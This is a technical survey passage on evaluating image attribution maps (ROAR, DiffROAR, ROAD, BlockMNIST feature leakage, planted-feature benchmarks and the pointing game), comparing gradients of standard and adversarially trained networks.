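Removing the pixels that a good map ranks highest should take away information the new network needs, so lower accuracy means a better map. The team removed 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent of the pixels from images in ImageNet, Birdsnap (birds) and Food 101 (dishes), and trained five ResNet-50 networks for each setting.

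A ResNet-50 trained on unmodified images classified 76.7 per cent of ImageNet test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent when a random 90 per cent of the pixels were replaced, but a network trained on such images reached 63.5 per cent. Most of the first drop therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the images, not from lost information.

The team also built an artificial dataset with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information about the label, and tested the worst possible ranking, which put those four last. Removing inputs in that order without retraining still lowered accuracy quickly, which made the ranking look reasonable. With retraining, accuracy held steady until 75 per cent of the inputs were gone and removal reached the four informative ones.

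ROAR has two controls that ignore the model, a random ranking of the pixels and a ranking by a Sobel filter, which is a simple edge detector. On all three datasets, the input gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than the random ranking at every removal level, and no better than the Sobel filter. SmoothGrad was also worse than random, but two of its variants, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

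This study's often-cited finding that common attribution methods are no better than chance probably came partly from ranking pixels by signed values. When the team squared the basic maps before ranking the pixels, all three methods did slightly better than random. Squaring removes the sign, so a pixel with a large negative gradient moves from the bottom of the ranking to the top.

Hooker's team also tried the reverse test, keep-and-retrain, which keeps the top-ranked pixels and replaces the rest. If the attribution map is good, a new network trained on these images should have high accuracy. The attribution methods all scored within a narrow range, so this test distinguished between them less clearly than remove-and-retrain.

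### Scores that rise with the attack budget

All of those networks were standard models. Kim and colleagues ran both tests on robust networks, using a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10 that reached 73.6 per cent accuracy with standard training. They trained versions of it against $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks of many strengths. The $\ell_2$ budgets, for example, went up to 1.6 in steps of 0.08, with pixel values scaled from −1 to 1. They ranked pixels by the loss gradient or by gradient times input, and trained three new networks for each map type and removal level.

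Let $a(t)$ be the new networks' accuracy after removal of the top-ranked fraction $t$, $b(t)$ their accuracy after removal of the bottom-ranked fraction $t$, and $r(t)$ their accuracy after random removal. The two scores are differences between areas under these curves:

$$\mu_{\text{ROAR}} = \int_0^1 \big(r(t) - a(t)\big)\,dt, \qquad \mu_{\text{KAR}} = \int_0^1 \big(b(t) - r(t)\big)\,dt$$

Higher is better for both scores, and a random ranking gets zero because the random curve is subtracted. That curve doesn't depend on the model that produced the maps, so subtracting it doesn't correct for any difference between two models.

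Both scores rose strongly with the attack budget, except for the keep-and-retrain score of the plain loss gradient on networks trained against $\ell_2$ attacks. Gradient times input scored higher than the plain gradient, as the team expected for tests that remove pixels.

The scores also fell almost steadily as the original network's accuracy on clean images rose, again except for $\ell_2$ training under keep-and-retrain. Kim's team call this a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. For a given loss of accuracy, $\ell_2$ training gave slightly better ROAR scores, while $\ell_\infty$ training gave much better keep-and-retrain scores. They suggest that gradients from $\ell_2$-trained networks better identify important pixels, and gradients from $\ell_\infty$-trained networks better identify unimportant ones.

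### DiffROAR

Shah and colleagues objected that ROAR looks at only one end of the ranking. If large gradients mark the relevant pixels, then the top-ranked pixels should be more useful than the bottom-ranked ones, so they compared the two directly:

$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{Acc}(\text{top } k) - \text{Acc}(\text{bottom } k)$$

Here $\text{Acc}(\text{top } k)$ is the accuracy of a new network trained and tested on images that keep only the top-ranked fraction $k$ of pixels, with the rest set to zero. $\text{Acc}(\text{bottom } k)$ is the same for the bottom-ranked fraction $k$.

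Suppose that images have four pixels and belong to two equally common classes. Pixel 1 always matches the class, pixel 2 matches it 80 per cent of the time, and pixels 3 and 4 are random. The table compares the best ranking with its reverse, in percentage points:

| Pixels kept | Ranking 1, 2, 3, 4 | Ranking 4, 3, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 100 − 50 = +50 | 50 − 100 = −50 |
| 50% | 100 − 50 = +50 | 50 − 100 = −50 |
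| 75% | 100 − 80 = +20 | 80 − 100 = −20 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Above 50 per cent the two sets of pixels overlap, so the score shrinks towards zero.

DiffROAR is closely related to Kim's scores. Keeping the top 30 per cent of pixels is the same as removing the bottom 70 per cent, so $\text{DiffROAR}(k) = b(1-k) - a(1-k)$. If both studies used the same filler, the average of DiffROAR over all values of $k$ would equal $\mu_{\text{ROAR}} + \mu_{\text{KAR}}$. The newer DiffROAR study also breaks results down by the fraction of pixels kept and uses larger networks and more datasets.

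Shah's team ranked pixels by the absolute value of the logit gradient and averaged each score over five runs. As baselines they used a random ranking, which scores zero on average, and the ranking from a linear model, which is the same for every image. The four datasets gave these results:

| Dataset | Network | Standard model | Robust models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | Two hidden layers, fully connected | Positive | Positive, and 10 to 30 points higher when 10% of pixels remain |
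| Fashion-MNIST | Two hidden layers, fully connected | Mostly no better than the baselines | Positive |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | Negative when under about 40% of pixels remain | Positive |
| ImageNet-10 (ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes) | ResNet-18 | Negative when under about 40% of pixels remain | Positive |

On all four datasets, a larger attack budget in training gave a higher score. The negative scores mean that a new network learned more from the pixels with the smallest gradients than from those with the largest.

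The contrast between standard and robust models didn't depend on the learning rate, momentum or weight decay of the new networks. Filling the removed pixels with random noise also left the CIFAR-10 results unchanged.

Three other architectures showed the same contrast, but their standard models scored nearer to zero. With 20 per cent of the pixels kept, the standard DenseNet-121, Inception v3 and VGG-11 scored about −5, 2 and 1, while versions trained with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 6/255 scored about 15. The advantage of robust models seems fairly general, but the clearly negative score may be specific to particular networks.

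### The original model drops out of the test

Once the masks exist, these scores no longer depend on the original model, only on the masks, the images, the labels and the architecture of the new network. The robust model's maps would therefore get the same high score if they were presented as explanations of the standard model. *GANMEX* (2020) similarly describes ROAR as more of an indicator of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset.

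Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, give a minimal example. An image has two random pixels, and the label equals the first. Depending on the model, some attribution maps rank pixel 1 highest and others rank pixel 2 highest. Replacing every map with one that always ranks pixel 1 highest removes all information about the model from the maps. The ROAR score still improves, because the pixel that determines the label is now always removed first.

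The toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues shows how this affects a comparison between standard and robust models. Its standard classifier relies on many weak features, and its robust classifier on one strong feature that is right 95 per cent of the time. Suppose there are 99 weak features, independent of one another given the label, each of which predicts the label correctly 62 per cent of the time. If the new classifier makes the best possible use of the features it gets, the DiffROAR scores are:

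| Features kept | Standard classifier's map | Robust classifier's map |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 62 − 95 = −33 | 95 − 62 = +33 |
| 10% | 83 − 96 = −13 | 96 − 83 = +13 |
| 40% | 97 − 99 = −2 | 99 − 97 = +2 |

The standard model has a negative score at small $k$ and the robust model a positive one, which closely resembles what Shah et al. found on CIFAR-10. Both maps are faithful, but their scores differ because the strong feature is informative on its own, whereas the weak ones are useful only in large numbers.

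Hooker and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They accept that the new network isn't the one that produced the maps, but argue that if accuracy falls much further than it does after random removal, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. Shah's team assume that the old and new networks learn the same features, and they call this assumption the major limitation of their test.

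The assumption is reasonable when comparing two attribution methods on the same standard model, but much weaker here, because a standard and a robust ResNet-50 clearly learn different things despite having the same architecture. The new networks only have to be accurate on unperturbed images, so they probably resemble the standard model more closely. This might be expected to help the standard model's maps, which makes the robust models' lead more impressive as a finding about label information, but the lead doesn't show that the robust gradient describes the robust model.

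Shah's team also computed DiffROAR without retraining, using the original network to classify the masked images. This version tests the original model, but the masked images are again unfamiliar to it. For ResNets, the standard models' scores were still negative and the robust models' scores positive. For the fully connected networks, both kinds of model had positive scores. The team see this inconsistency as a reason to prefer retraining, since the networks may react differently to masked images. But the ResNet result without retraining is arguably better evidence about faithfulness than the main experiment.

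### Redundant pixels and smooth masks

Images contain redundant information, which can keep these tests from detecting a faithful ranking. In the earlier example, two pixels always have equal values and the model uses only the first. Removing the first pixel changes this model's score, but a new network trained without that pixel learns to use the second. ROAR therefore records no drop in accuracy, and DiffROAR gives zero for both the correct ranking and its reverse.

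Shah's team describe an extreme case, a dataset in which all inputs are negative in one class and positive in the other, so no ranking can do better than any other. Hooker's team expect that a sudden drop in accuracy at some removal level would reveal a group of redundant inputs, because accuracy should fall once the last copy is gone. The drop would show that the group matters, but not which of its inputs the model used.

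In photographs, the redundancy is mostly between neighbours. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured a correlation of 0.89 between directly adjacent pixels in CIFAR-10. A network can learn to guess a single missing pixel from the pixels around it, but it can't do the same for a large hole. The shape of the removed area therefore matters, even if its position is random. Song's team demonstrated this on CUB-200, a dataset of bird photographs, by removing either scattered random pixels or one random rectangle:

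| Pixels removed | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

The rectangle scores far better on ROAR than the scattered pixels, although neither is based on a model.

The same bias affects real attribution maps. Song's team blurred maps with a Gaussian filter, which uses only the map and so can't add information about the model. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets. Among the unblurred maps, smoothness alone accounted for 82 to 95 per cent of the variation in accuracy between attribution methods, depending on the dataset and the removal level. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar effect on CIFAR-10, where smoothing the maps of its own method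 raised the ROAR score to GradCAM's level.

This may explain some of what Hooker's team found. Gradients of standard models are noisy, so removing their top pixels leaves scattered holes that a new network can fill in. It could also affect the comparison with robust models, whose gradients are less noisy. In Kim's study, $\ell_2$-trained networks had smooth gradients and $\ell_\infty$-trained networks had sparse, broken-up ones. The $\ell_2$-trained networks did slightly better on ROAR, which is the result a preference for smooth masks would produce.

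DiffROAR is less exposed to this problem. When a random map is blurred, its top-ranked and bottom-ranked pixels form equally smooth patches, so the score should stay near zero. Smoothness could still enlarge an existing difference. In a noisy map, the top and bottom pixels are both scattered over the whole image, so the images used to retrain each network still show roughly what the object looks like. A smooth map can put the object in one set of pixels and the background in the other. A simple control would be to blur the standard model's maps until they are as smooth as the robust model's and then recompute DiffROAR. Song's team tested no robust models, and there seems to be no published experiment of this kind.

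### When the mask gives away the class

A mask's shape can also carry information about the label. In an example from Rong's team, the label depends on whether an object is on the left or the right. A sensible map marks the object, and ROAR then removes it. The retrained network still classifies every image correctly by using the position of the hole, so ROAR gives the map a bad score even though it marked the object correctly.

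They describe the problem with mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much one quantity tells us about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the masked image. Then

$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x')$$

The left side determines how accurate the new network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which the test should measure, and the second is the information in the mask itself. The third term can cancel the second, but it is zero if one can recover the mask from the image, which is nearly always possible with a constant filler colour. A network that Rong's team trained to spot the filled pixels made almost no mistakes.

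To test how much the masks reveal, the team trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 masks alone, without pixel values. On masks from integrated gradients with SmoothGrad, the network reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for a network given the full images.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) describes a more extreme case in methods that train one network to select pixels and a second to classify the image from them. On MNIST, one such method selected a single pixel per image, and its second network still classified 96.0 per cent of the digits correctly. The first network had classified the digit itself and encoded the answer in the pixel's position. ROAR can't detect this, because the retrained network can learn the same code.

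The attribution maps of robust models seem prone to such leakage because they trace the outlines of objects, and an outline often identifies the object. The maps may also encode the model's prediction, since the gradient is computed for the predicted class and a robust model's gradient for "horse" might look different from its gradient for "deer" on the same photograph.

In ROAR, a mask that reveals the class keeps accuracy high, which lowers the attribution map's score. Kim's ROAR scores rose with the attack budget despite any such leakage. In keep-and-retrain, high accuracy raises the score, so leakage may have made those scores too high.

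The published DiffROAR results already partly show whether mask shapes alone could explain the scores. Suppose a network trained only on masks gets 60 per cent accuracy from the positions of the top 10 per cent of pixels and 40 per cent from the positions of the bottom 10 per cent. At $k = 10\%$, the mask shapes alone would produce a score of +20. At $k = 90\%$, they would produce a score of −20, because the image that keeps the top pixels has its holes at the bottom 10 per cent of positions, and the image that keeps the bottom pixels has its holes at the top 10 per cent. At $k = 50\%$, the score would be zero, because the two masks are exact complements and reveal the same amount.

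If mask shapes were the whole explanation, the curve for robust models would therefore have opposite signs on either side of 50 per cent. But the loss-gradient scores of the robust ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10 were positive at every level below 100 per cent, including 50. At that level, the values of the top-ranked pixels must have been more useful than the values of the bottom-ranked ones. (The argument is less secure for Fashion-MNIST, where much of the background is black and looks the same as a removed pixel.)

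Leakage could still inflate the scores at small $k$, where the pixel values contain less information and the mask shapes matter more. The negative scores of the standard ResNets are also harder to interpret, because they occur only when fewer than about 40 per cent of the pixels remain. They could be negative partly because the bottom-ranked positions reveal more about the class than the top-ranked ones.

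### Controls that would help

An edge map would be the easiest baseline to add. Shah's team compared their maps with random rankings and linear models but not with an edge detector, which Hooker's team had used in ROAR. If a Sobel filter got the same DiffROAR score as a robust model's gradient, that score would require no knowledge of the model. If the gradient scored higher, the difference could come from useful pixel values or from a prediction encoded in the mask. Training a network on the masks alone, as Rong's team did, would help separate these two explanations.

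Jethani's team propose a different remedy, EVAL-X. They train one evaluator on images with random pixels hidden, each with probability one half, and use it to judge every map. Because the random masks are unrelated to the class, the evaluator does not learn to infer the class from their shape. On MNIST, its accuracy was 11.4 per cent on the single-pixel selections, close to chance, and 86.7 per cent on selections from a method designed to avoid encoding the class in the choice of pixels.

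The same evaluator could score maps from both a standard and a robust model, which would also save a great deal of retraining. But it would be somewhat less reliable on solid patches, because random masks almost never contain them. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) instead plants a trigger in the images. Removing the trigger uncovers ordinary image content unrelated to the trigger's target class, so the mask leaks almost nothing about that class.

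None of these controls tests the original model. Swapping the masks could do so. The standard and robust networks would each classify images masked according to their own attribution map and images masked according to the other network's map. If each map describes its own model, each network should lose more accuracy when the pixels are removed according to its own map. If the robust network's map reduced accuracy more for both networks, it would mainly be a good guide to where the object is. Both networks would first need some training on masked images, for the reasons shown in Jain's experiments with LIME.

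### Tests with less visible holes

Rong's team used their analysis to design ROAD ("remove and debias"), which fills in removed pixels less visibly. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours get twice the weight of the diagonal ones. If some neighbours are missing too, ROAD solves for all the missing pixels together.

With a constant filler, the ranking of eight attribution methods depended heavily on the order of removal. Rankings from removing the most relevant pixels first had a correlation of −0.01 with rankings from removing the least relevant first. The new filler raised this correlation to 0.61. Retraining also had little effect on the rankings with the new filler. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84. ROAD therefore skips retraining,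 which cuts the time to evaluate one method from about 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

ROAD still favors smooth maps. Blurring the maps improved the ROAD score in 78 of Song's 81 comparisons, slightly more often than in ROAR. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, warns that removal tests remain sensitive to the size of the removed pieces, what replaces them, and whether the test tracks the predicted or the true class.

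ROAD and DiffROAR give very different results for robust models. Bhusal and colleagues computed ROAD on 1,000 images per dataset that all the networks in their comparison classified correctly. Adversarial training hardly changed the input gradient's score on CIFAR-10 or Fashion-MNIST, the same two datasets on which Shah's team, using DiffROAR, found a clear advantage for robust models. The two results are compatible if adversarial training moves the gradient towards pixels that carry label information without making it a much better guide to how the model reacts when those pixels are removed. But ROAD does not retrain the model, so it has the same problems as comparing raw deletion scores between networks.

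*Smaller is Better* (2025) reports contrary evidence. On photographs of traffic signs, an adversarially trained ResNet lost accuracy faster than the standard one as its top-ranked features were removed, especially over the first half of the removals. This favours the robust model's map only if the network doesn't also lose accuracy faster when random features are removed. Oddly, the robust network's maps looked noisy in this study, so cleaner maps don't explain the steeper fall.

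## Tests on data where the informative pixels are known

In retraining tests, researchers have to infer where the label information lies from the accuracy of a new network. If they instead build the images themselves, with the label information in one known place and something unrelated to the label everywhere else, they can check an attribution map against that known location without masking photographs or training a second network.

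*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that a model may use the background of a photograph as well as the object, so ordinary photographs don't establish which pixels an attribution should highlight. Building a dataset with a planted feature only partly solves this, because the designer controls where the information is but not how a network uses it. Researchers still have to check that the trained network uses the planted feature and ignores the rest.

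### BlockMNIST

Shah and colleagues made each BlockMNIST image from two 28 × 28 blocks, stacked in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, called the null block, contains the same square patch with lines through it in every image. The design imitates photographs, in which the object can appear in different places and the background has edges and lines much like the object's.

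Standard and adversarially trained networks both classified 99.99 per cent of test images correctly. Blanking the null block changed almost none of their predictions, so the team concluded that the networks relied only on the digit.

The gradients of the standard networks, a ResNet-18 and a fully connected network, nevertheless marked both blocks. The gradients of the robust versions, trained with $\ell_2$ budgets of 2 and 4 respectively, marked the digit and left the null block almost empty. At several cut-offs, a much larger share of the top-ranked pixels fell in the null block for the standard networks than for the robust ones. The contrast was the same when the classes were 2 and 4, 3 and 7, or all ten digits.

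This test compares two models more fairly than deletion or insertion does. The digit is the informative region for both models, the test doesn't alter the image, and the share of top-ranked pixels doesn't depend on a model's confidence. The result also shows that robust gradients don't simply trace edges, because they leave out the null patch's many edges.

### Feature leakage

Shah's team suspected that the standard gradients marked the null block because other images have a digit there. They used the term "feature leakage" for gradients marking places that are informative about the class in other images but not in the one being explained.

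BlockMNIST-Top tests the leakage hypothesis by always placing the digit in the top block. The null block looks the same as before, but the bottom block never contains a digit. The gradients of standard networks trained on this dataset marked only the digit, as the hypothesis predicts. If standard gradients responded to any pattern of lines, they would have marked the null block too.

Networks trained on BlockMNIST-Top classified only about 55 per cent of images correctly when the digit was at the bottom. They had therefore learned to rely on the top of the image, even though a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere. Noisy gradients are also unlikely to be left over from the random initial weights. On four ordinary image datasets, the gradients after training were at least ten times larger than those before training and uncorrelated with them.

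The team then proved that leakage occurs in a simplified version of the dataset. An input consists of $d$ blocks, and the label $y$ is 1 or −1:

$$x = [\,\eta g_1,\; \dots,\; y u^* + \eta g_j,\; \dots,\; \eta g_d\,]$$

The signal $u^*$ is a fixed vector of length 1. It appears in a single block $j$, drawn at random from the first half of the blocks, and its sign gives the label. The vectors $g_i$ are random noise of length at most 1, and $\eta$ is smaller than $1/(10d)$.

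The theorem is about a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, in the limit of infinite width. An earlier result shows that if gradient descent on such a network converges, it converges to a max-margin classifier. This is the classifier that makes the lowest score for the correct label, over all inputs, as high as possible for a given size of the weights. Shah's team proved that there is a max-margin classifier whose loss gradient satisfies, for every input,

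$$\|\nabla_{x_i} L\| = c > 0 \;\text{ for } i \le d/2, \qquad \|\nabla_{x_i} L\| = 0 \;\text{ for } i > d/2$$

The gradient is thus equally large in every block that could have contained the signal, so it can't be used to identify the block that does. The theorem doesn't show that every max-margin classifier behaves this way and doesn't cover deep networks.

### Ten coordinates

In the smallest case, each input has ten blocks of one number each and no noise. All the numbers are zero except one of the first five, which is 1 or −1. Shah's team trained a linear model, a standard network with 10,000 hidden units, and an adversarially trained version with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.35. All three classified every test input correctly.

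The linear model has the same gradient for every input, so its gradient can't show which coordinate carries the signal in a given input. The standard network's gradient can vary with the input, but it was also equal across the first five coordinates. The robust network's gradient clearly marked the coordinate with the signal.

The formulas show why. Write $s = x_1 + \dots + x_5$. Up to a constant factor, the max-margin classifier from the proof is

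$$f_{\text{std}}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 + s) - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - s)$$

which equals $2s$ whenever $s$ is between −1 and 1. The network has found a solution that adds up the five coordinates, just as a linear model would.

The team couldn't derive the robust solution, but conjectured that it is proportional to

$$f_{\text{rob}}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \big[\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_i - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-3x_i - 1)\big]$$

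This function ignores any coordinate between −1/3 and 1/3. The team proved that its gradient is zero everywhere except at the signal coordinate. For an input with $x_3 = 1$ and zeros elsewhere, the three functions compare as follows:

| | Linear | Standard | Robust (conjectured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates with a non-zero gradient | 1 to 5, equally | 1 to 5, equally | 3 only |
| Score after setting $x_3$ to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
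| Score after setting $x_2$ to −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shift of every coordinate that brings the score to 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The three functions respond identically when the signal disappears and when a contradictory signal appears in an empty coordinate. They differ only in how they respond to small changes. An attacker who lowers each of the first five coordinates by slightly more than 0.2 fools the standard network, because the five changes add up to more than the signal. The robust function's output is unaffected by changes to the empty coordinates until they exceed 1/3.

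The conjecture can't be right in every detail. Shah's team stated it for budgets close to 0.5, but the conjectured function already fails at 0.4, while one with a higher threshold would not. The general picture is better supported, because in an adversarially trained network with 50,000 hidden units, the units that responded mainly to a single coordinate had the most influence on the output. Most units also had a negative bias, which acts as a threshold.

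Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) later proved a similar result for another kind of artificial data in *Feature Averaging*. In their setting, gradient descent makes each hidden unit respond to an average of several features instead of just one, and an attacker can exploit this by pushing the input against the average. The standard network in the ten-coordinate example has the same weakness.

### Is the leaky gradient wrong?

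The standard network reacts to small changes in the empty coordinates, and an attacker can use those reactions to flip its prediction. A gradient that marks these coordinates therefore describes the network correctly, which is an objection to calling leakage a failure of the gradient. On BlockMNIST, adding faint traces of a digit to the null block may likewise change a standard network's score.

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* tested a ResNet-18 on images that each contained an MNIST digit and the letter A, which looked the same in every image and appeared either above or below the digit. The experiment directly measured how much the network's output changed when random noise was added to only the digit or only the letter. The standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was far greater for a network trained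 against $\ell_2$ attacks.

For small noise, the size of the change in the network's output depends on the length of the gradient within the noisy region, so the experiment measures much the same thing as the gradient map, but through the output. The result fits the objection well. Adversarial training changed what the network responds to, and the gradient changed accordingly.

Shah's team accept that standard gradients include these hypothetical changes, and say that this seems natural in hindsight. They reply that people use attribution maps to find the parts of an image that mattered for its prediction. Someone who sees digit-like marks on the null block will probably conclude that the block itself influenced the prediction, but blanking the block shows that it almost never did.

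Both sides are right, but about different kinds of faithfulness. The objection concerns how the classifier responds to tiny changes, while the reply concerns what the classifier used for this prediction, which is closer to the effect of removing an input.

 

The ten-coordinate example shows how much the two questions differ. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) distinguish several senses in which a feature can be irrelevant. A feature is pointwise irrelevant if the model's derivative with respect to it is zero at a given input, locally irrelevant if the output doesn't depend on it anywhere near that input, and globally irrelevant if the output never depends on it. These three senses concern only the model. Statistical irrelevance is a property of the data alone, and means that a feature adds no information about the label once the other features are known.

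When the signal is in $x_3$, the empty coordinate $x_2$ is pointwise and locally irrelevant to the conjectured robust function, but globally relevant, because a large enough value there would change the score. For the standard network, $x_2$ is relevant in all three senses. It is also statistically relevant, because it carries the label in a fifth of all inputs. The last five coordinates are irrelevant in every sense, and both gradients omit them. The standard gradient is therefore a good guide to which coordinates matter across the dataset, but a poor guide to which one mattered for this input. The reverse is true of the robust gradient, which also does not show that a contradictory signal in $x_2$ would cancel the score.

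Shah's check that the networks ignore the null block is also incomplete. A network with 99.99 per cent accuracy must use the digit, but it could still react to the null block, as the standard network in the ten-coordinate example reacts to empty coordinates despite perfect accuracy. Blanking the block is a better check, but Shah's team reported only whether the predicted class changed, not how much the score changed. Their occlusion results suggest that the score may change. Occlusion, which covers one small patch at a time and records the effect on the score, also marked the null block on standard networks. This could be another effect of unfamiliar images, because covering part of the block creates a pattern the network has never seen. Measuring how much the logits change when the whole block is removed would help to settle whether the score depends on it.

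Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score backwards through the layers, also leaked on standard networks. On robust networks, only LRP leaked, and only on the ResNet-18. LRP also marked the null patch on BlockMNIST-Top with a standard ResNet-18, where there was nothing to leak, so its failures probably have a cause other than leakage.

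### Robust networks that still leak

Shah's evidence for the other attribution methods consists of example maps. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, put a number on the leakage. They applied integrated gradients to the null block and took the $\ell_2$ norm of the pixel scores, averaged over images. A network that ignored the block would get zero. These are their results for a fully connected network, with accuracies in per cent:

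| Training | Leakage | Accuracy | Accuracy under $\ell_2$ attack | Accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.657 | 99.12 | 73.57 | 0.00 |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 3.461 | 94.56 | 83.46 | 21.14 |
| Adversarial, one attack step | 3.324 | 99.02 | 87.48 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial, repeated attack steps | 2.313 | 98.97 | 92.75 | 28.05 |

Adversarial training with repeated steps reduced leakage by 37 per cent, a large improvement but much less than one would expect from the nearly empty null blocks in Shah's pictures. The gradient penalty made the network more robust but hardly reduced leakage. On a ResNet-18, the same penalty raised accuracy under $\ell_2$ attack from 39.46 to 89.69 per cent, while leakage fell only from 4.113 to 3.969. On a third architecture, VGG11, robustness improved but leakage rose. Yang and colleagues conclude that adversarial robustness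 isn't sufficient to prevent leakage.

The test measures the absolute size of the leakage rather than its share of the whole map, so if adversarial training made the logits smaller, that alone could account for some of the 37 per cent. This also makes the result for the gradient penalty more striking, because penalising the size of gradients should shrink the scores everywhere. Dividing the leakage by the norm of the digit block's scores would make the networks easier to compare.

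Positive and negative pixel scores can also cancel, so the scores in the null block can have a large norm even though Shah found that blanking the block does not change predictions.

### Other planted features

The comparisons of standard and adversarially trained networks on data with a planted feature all seem to use BlockMNIST or its close relatives. Many other benchmarks also plant a feature, but they mostly compare attribution methods. In 2019, for instance, Yang and Kim built image datasets on which several methods were more likely than the plain gradient to mark irrelevant features, according to Shah's team. These benchmarks are still useful here because they show which conclusions a planted feature can support.

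Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, added a small, barely visible patch of noise at a random place in every chest X-ray labelled normal. When they moved the patches to the X-rays with pneumonia, a ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 100 per cent to 0, which is unusually clear evidence that the network relied on the patch. They scored each attribution map by the intersection over union of the patch and an equal number of the map's top-ranked pixels, where 1 is a perfect match. The input gradient scored 0.017, SmoothGrad 0.045 and GradCAM 0.000. FullGrad, which also accounts for the network's bias terms, scored 0.528.

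The gradient thus almost completely missed the only feature that the network used. Leakage may be part of the reason, since the patch could appear anywhere, so every position carried the signal in some image. Bhalla and colleagues blame the failure on how the network reacts when irrelevant parts of the image are erased. They retrained the networks to tolerate such erasures while learning a mask for each image, and the masks scored 0.821. That score measures the learned masks, so it doesn't show that the gradients improved. Tolerance of erasures is also different from adversarial robustness.

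A map can also mark a planted feature for the wrong reason. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in three settings. A translucent watermark appeared on 80 per cent of dogs and 20 per cent of cats, on half of each, or on none. The network trained in the first setting clearly used the watermark, since its AUROC (the chance that it scores a random dog above a random cat) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped predicting the class.

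All five attribution methods in the study, including integrated gradients and two forms of LRP, marked the watermark however the network had been trained. Whether the test image had a watermark explained more than 45 per cent of the variation in how strongly the maps marked that area, while the watermark's role in training explained at most 3 per cent. If the study had included only the network trained on data where the watermark predicted the class, the maps would have appeared faithful. A planted-feature test of robust models needs the same control, with one network trained on data where the feature predicts the class and another trained on data where it doesn't.

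Clark's team also describe a case in which the designer's list of informative pixels is wrong. Suppose one pixel is the label plus some interference, $x_1 = y + n$, and another contains only the interference, $x_2 = n$. The second pixel is independent of the label, but the best classifier computes $x_1 - x_2$, so it needs both. Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor. A map that marks $x_2$ is faithful to the model, but a benchmark that counts only label-carrying pixels would record an error. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses a benchmark with this problem built in. Its images show geometric shapes on smoothed noise, and a network can use the noise around a shape to remove noise from the shape itself. The null block in BlockMNIST can't help in this way because it is the same in every image and doesn't overlap the digit.

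Some researchers avoid the uncertainty about what a network has learned by building the network by hand as well as the data. *XAI-Units* (2025) argues that the answers derived from artificial data can be trusted only when the model is also handmade. *AttributionLab* (2023) sets the weights by hand so that adding or removing any marked pixel provably changes the output by the same amount. This gives a firm test of an attribution method, but it can't be used to study adversarial training because the network isn't trained.

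The ground truth can also come from the trained network's behaviour. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) describes a dataset of artificial birds whose beaks, wings and other parts determine the class. The experimenter changes one part at a time and records the effect on the prediction, which gives a separate ground truth for each network. This would suit a comparison of standard and robust models, which may rely on different parts of the same bird.

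Having a separate ground truth for each network matters most when the planted feature is faint. If the noise patch in the X-rays is weaker than the attack budget, an adversarially trained network may learn to ignore it, and a correct attribution map for that network would then omit the patch. *Local Label-Informed Feature Transfer for Generating Ground-Truth Medical Images* (2026) provides data that could be used to check this. It pairs a healthy scan with an artificial diseased version that is identical outside a known region. Any difference between a network's scores for the two scans must come from that region, so comparing the scores shows how much each network uses the lesion without relying on an attribution map.

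## The pointing game and other tests against human-drawn boxes

Photographs, unlike artificial datasets, don't come with known correct attributions, so tests usually rely on a box that a person has drawn around the object. If a network labels a photograph "dog", its attribution map should mark the dog. These tests don't alter the image, and multiplying a map by a constant doesn't change its score, so they avoid some of the problems of using deletion and insertion to compare two models.

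### Three ways to score a map

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced the pointing game to measure how well a map picks out one kind of object in a crowded scene. The experimenter chooses a class that is present in the image, computes the map for that class and finds the pixel with the highest score. If the pixel lies on an object of that class, or within 15 pixels of one, it counts as a hit. The accuracy for each class is

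$$\text{Acc} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}$$

and the final score is the average over classes. It doesn't matter whether the network classified the image correctly.

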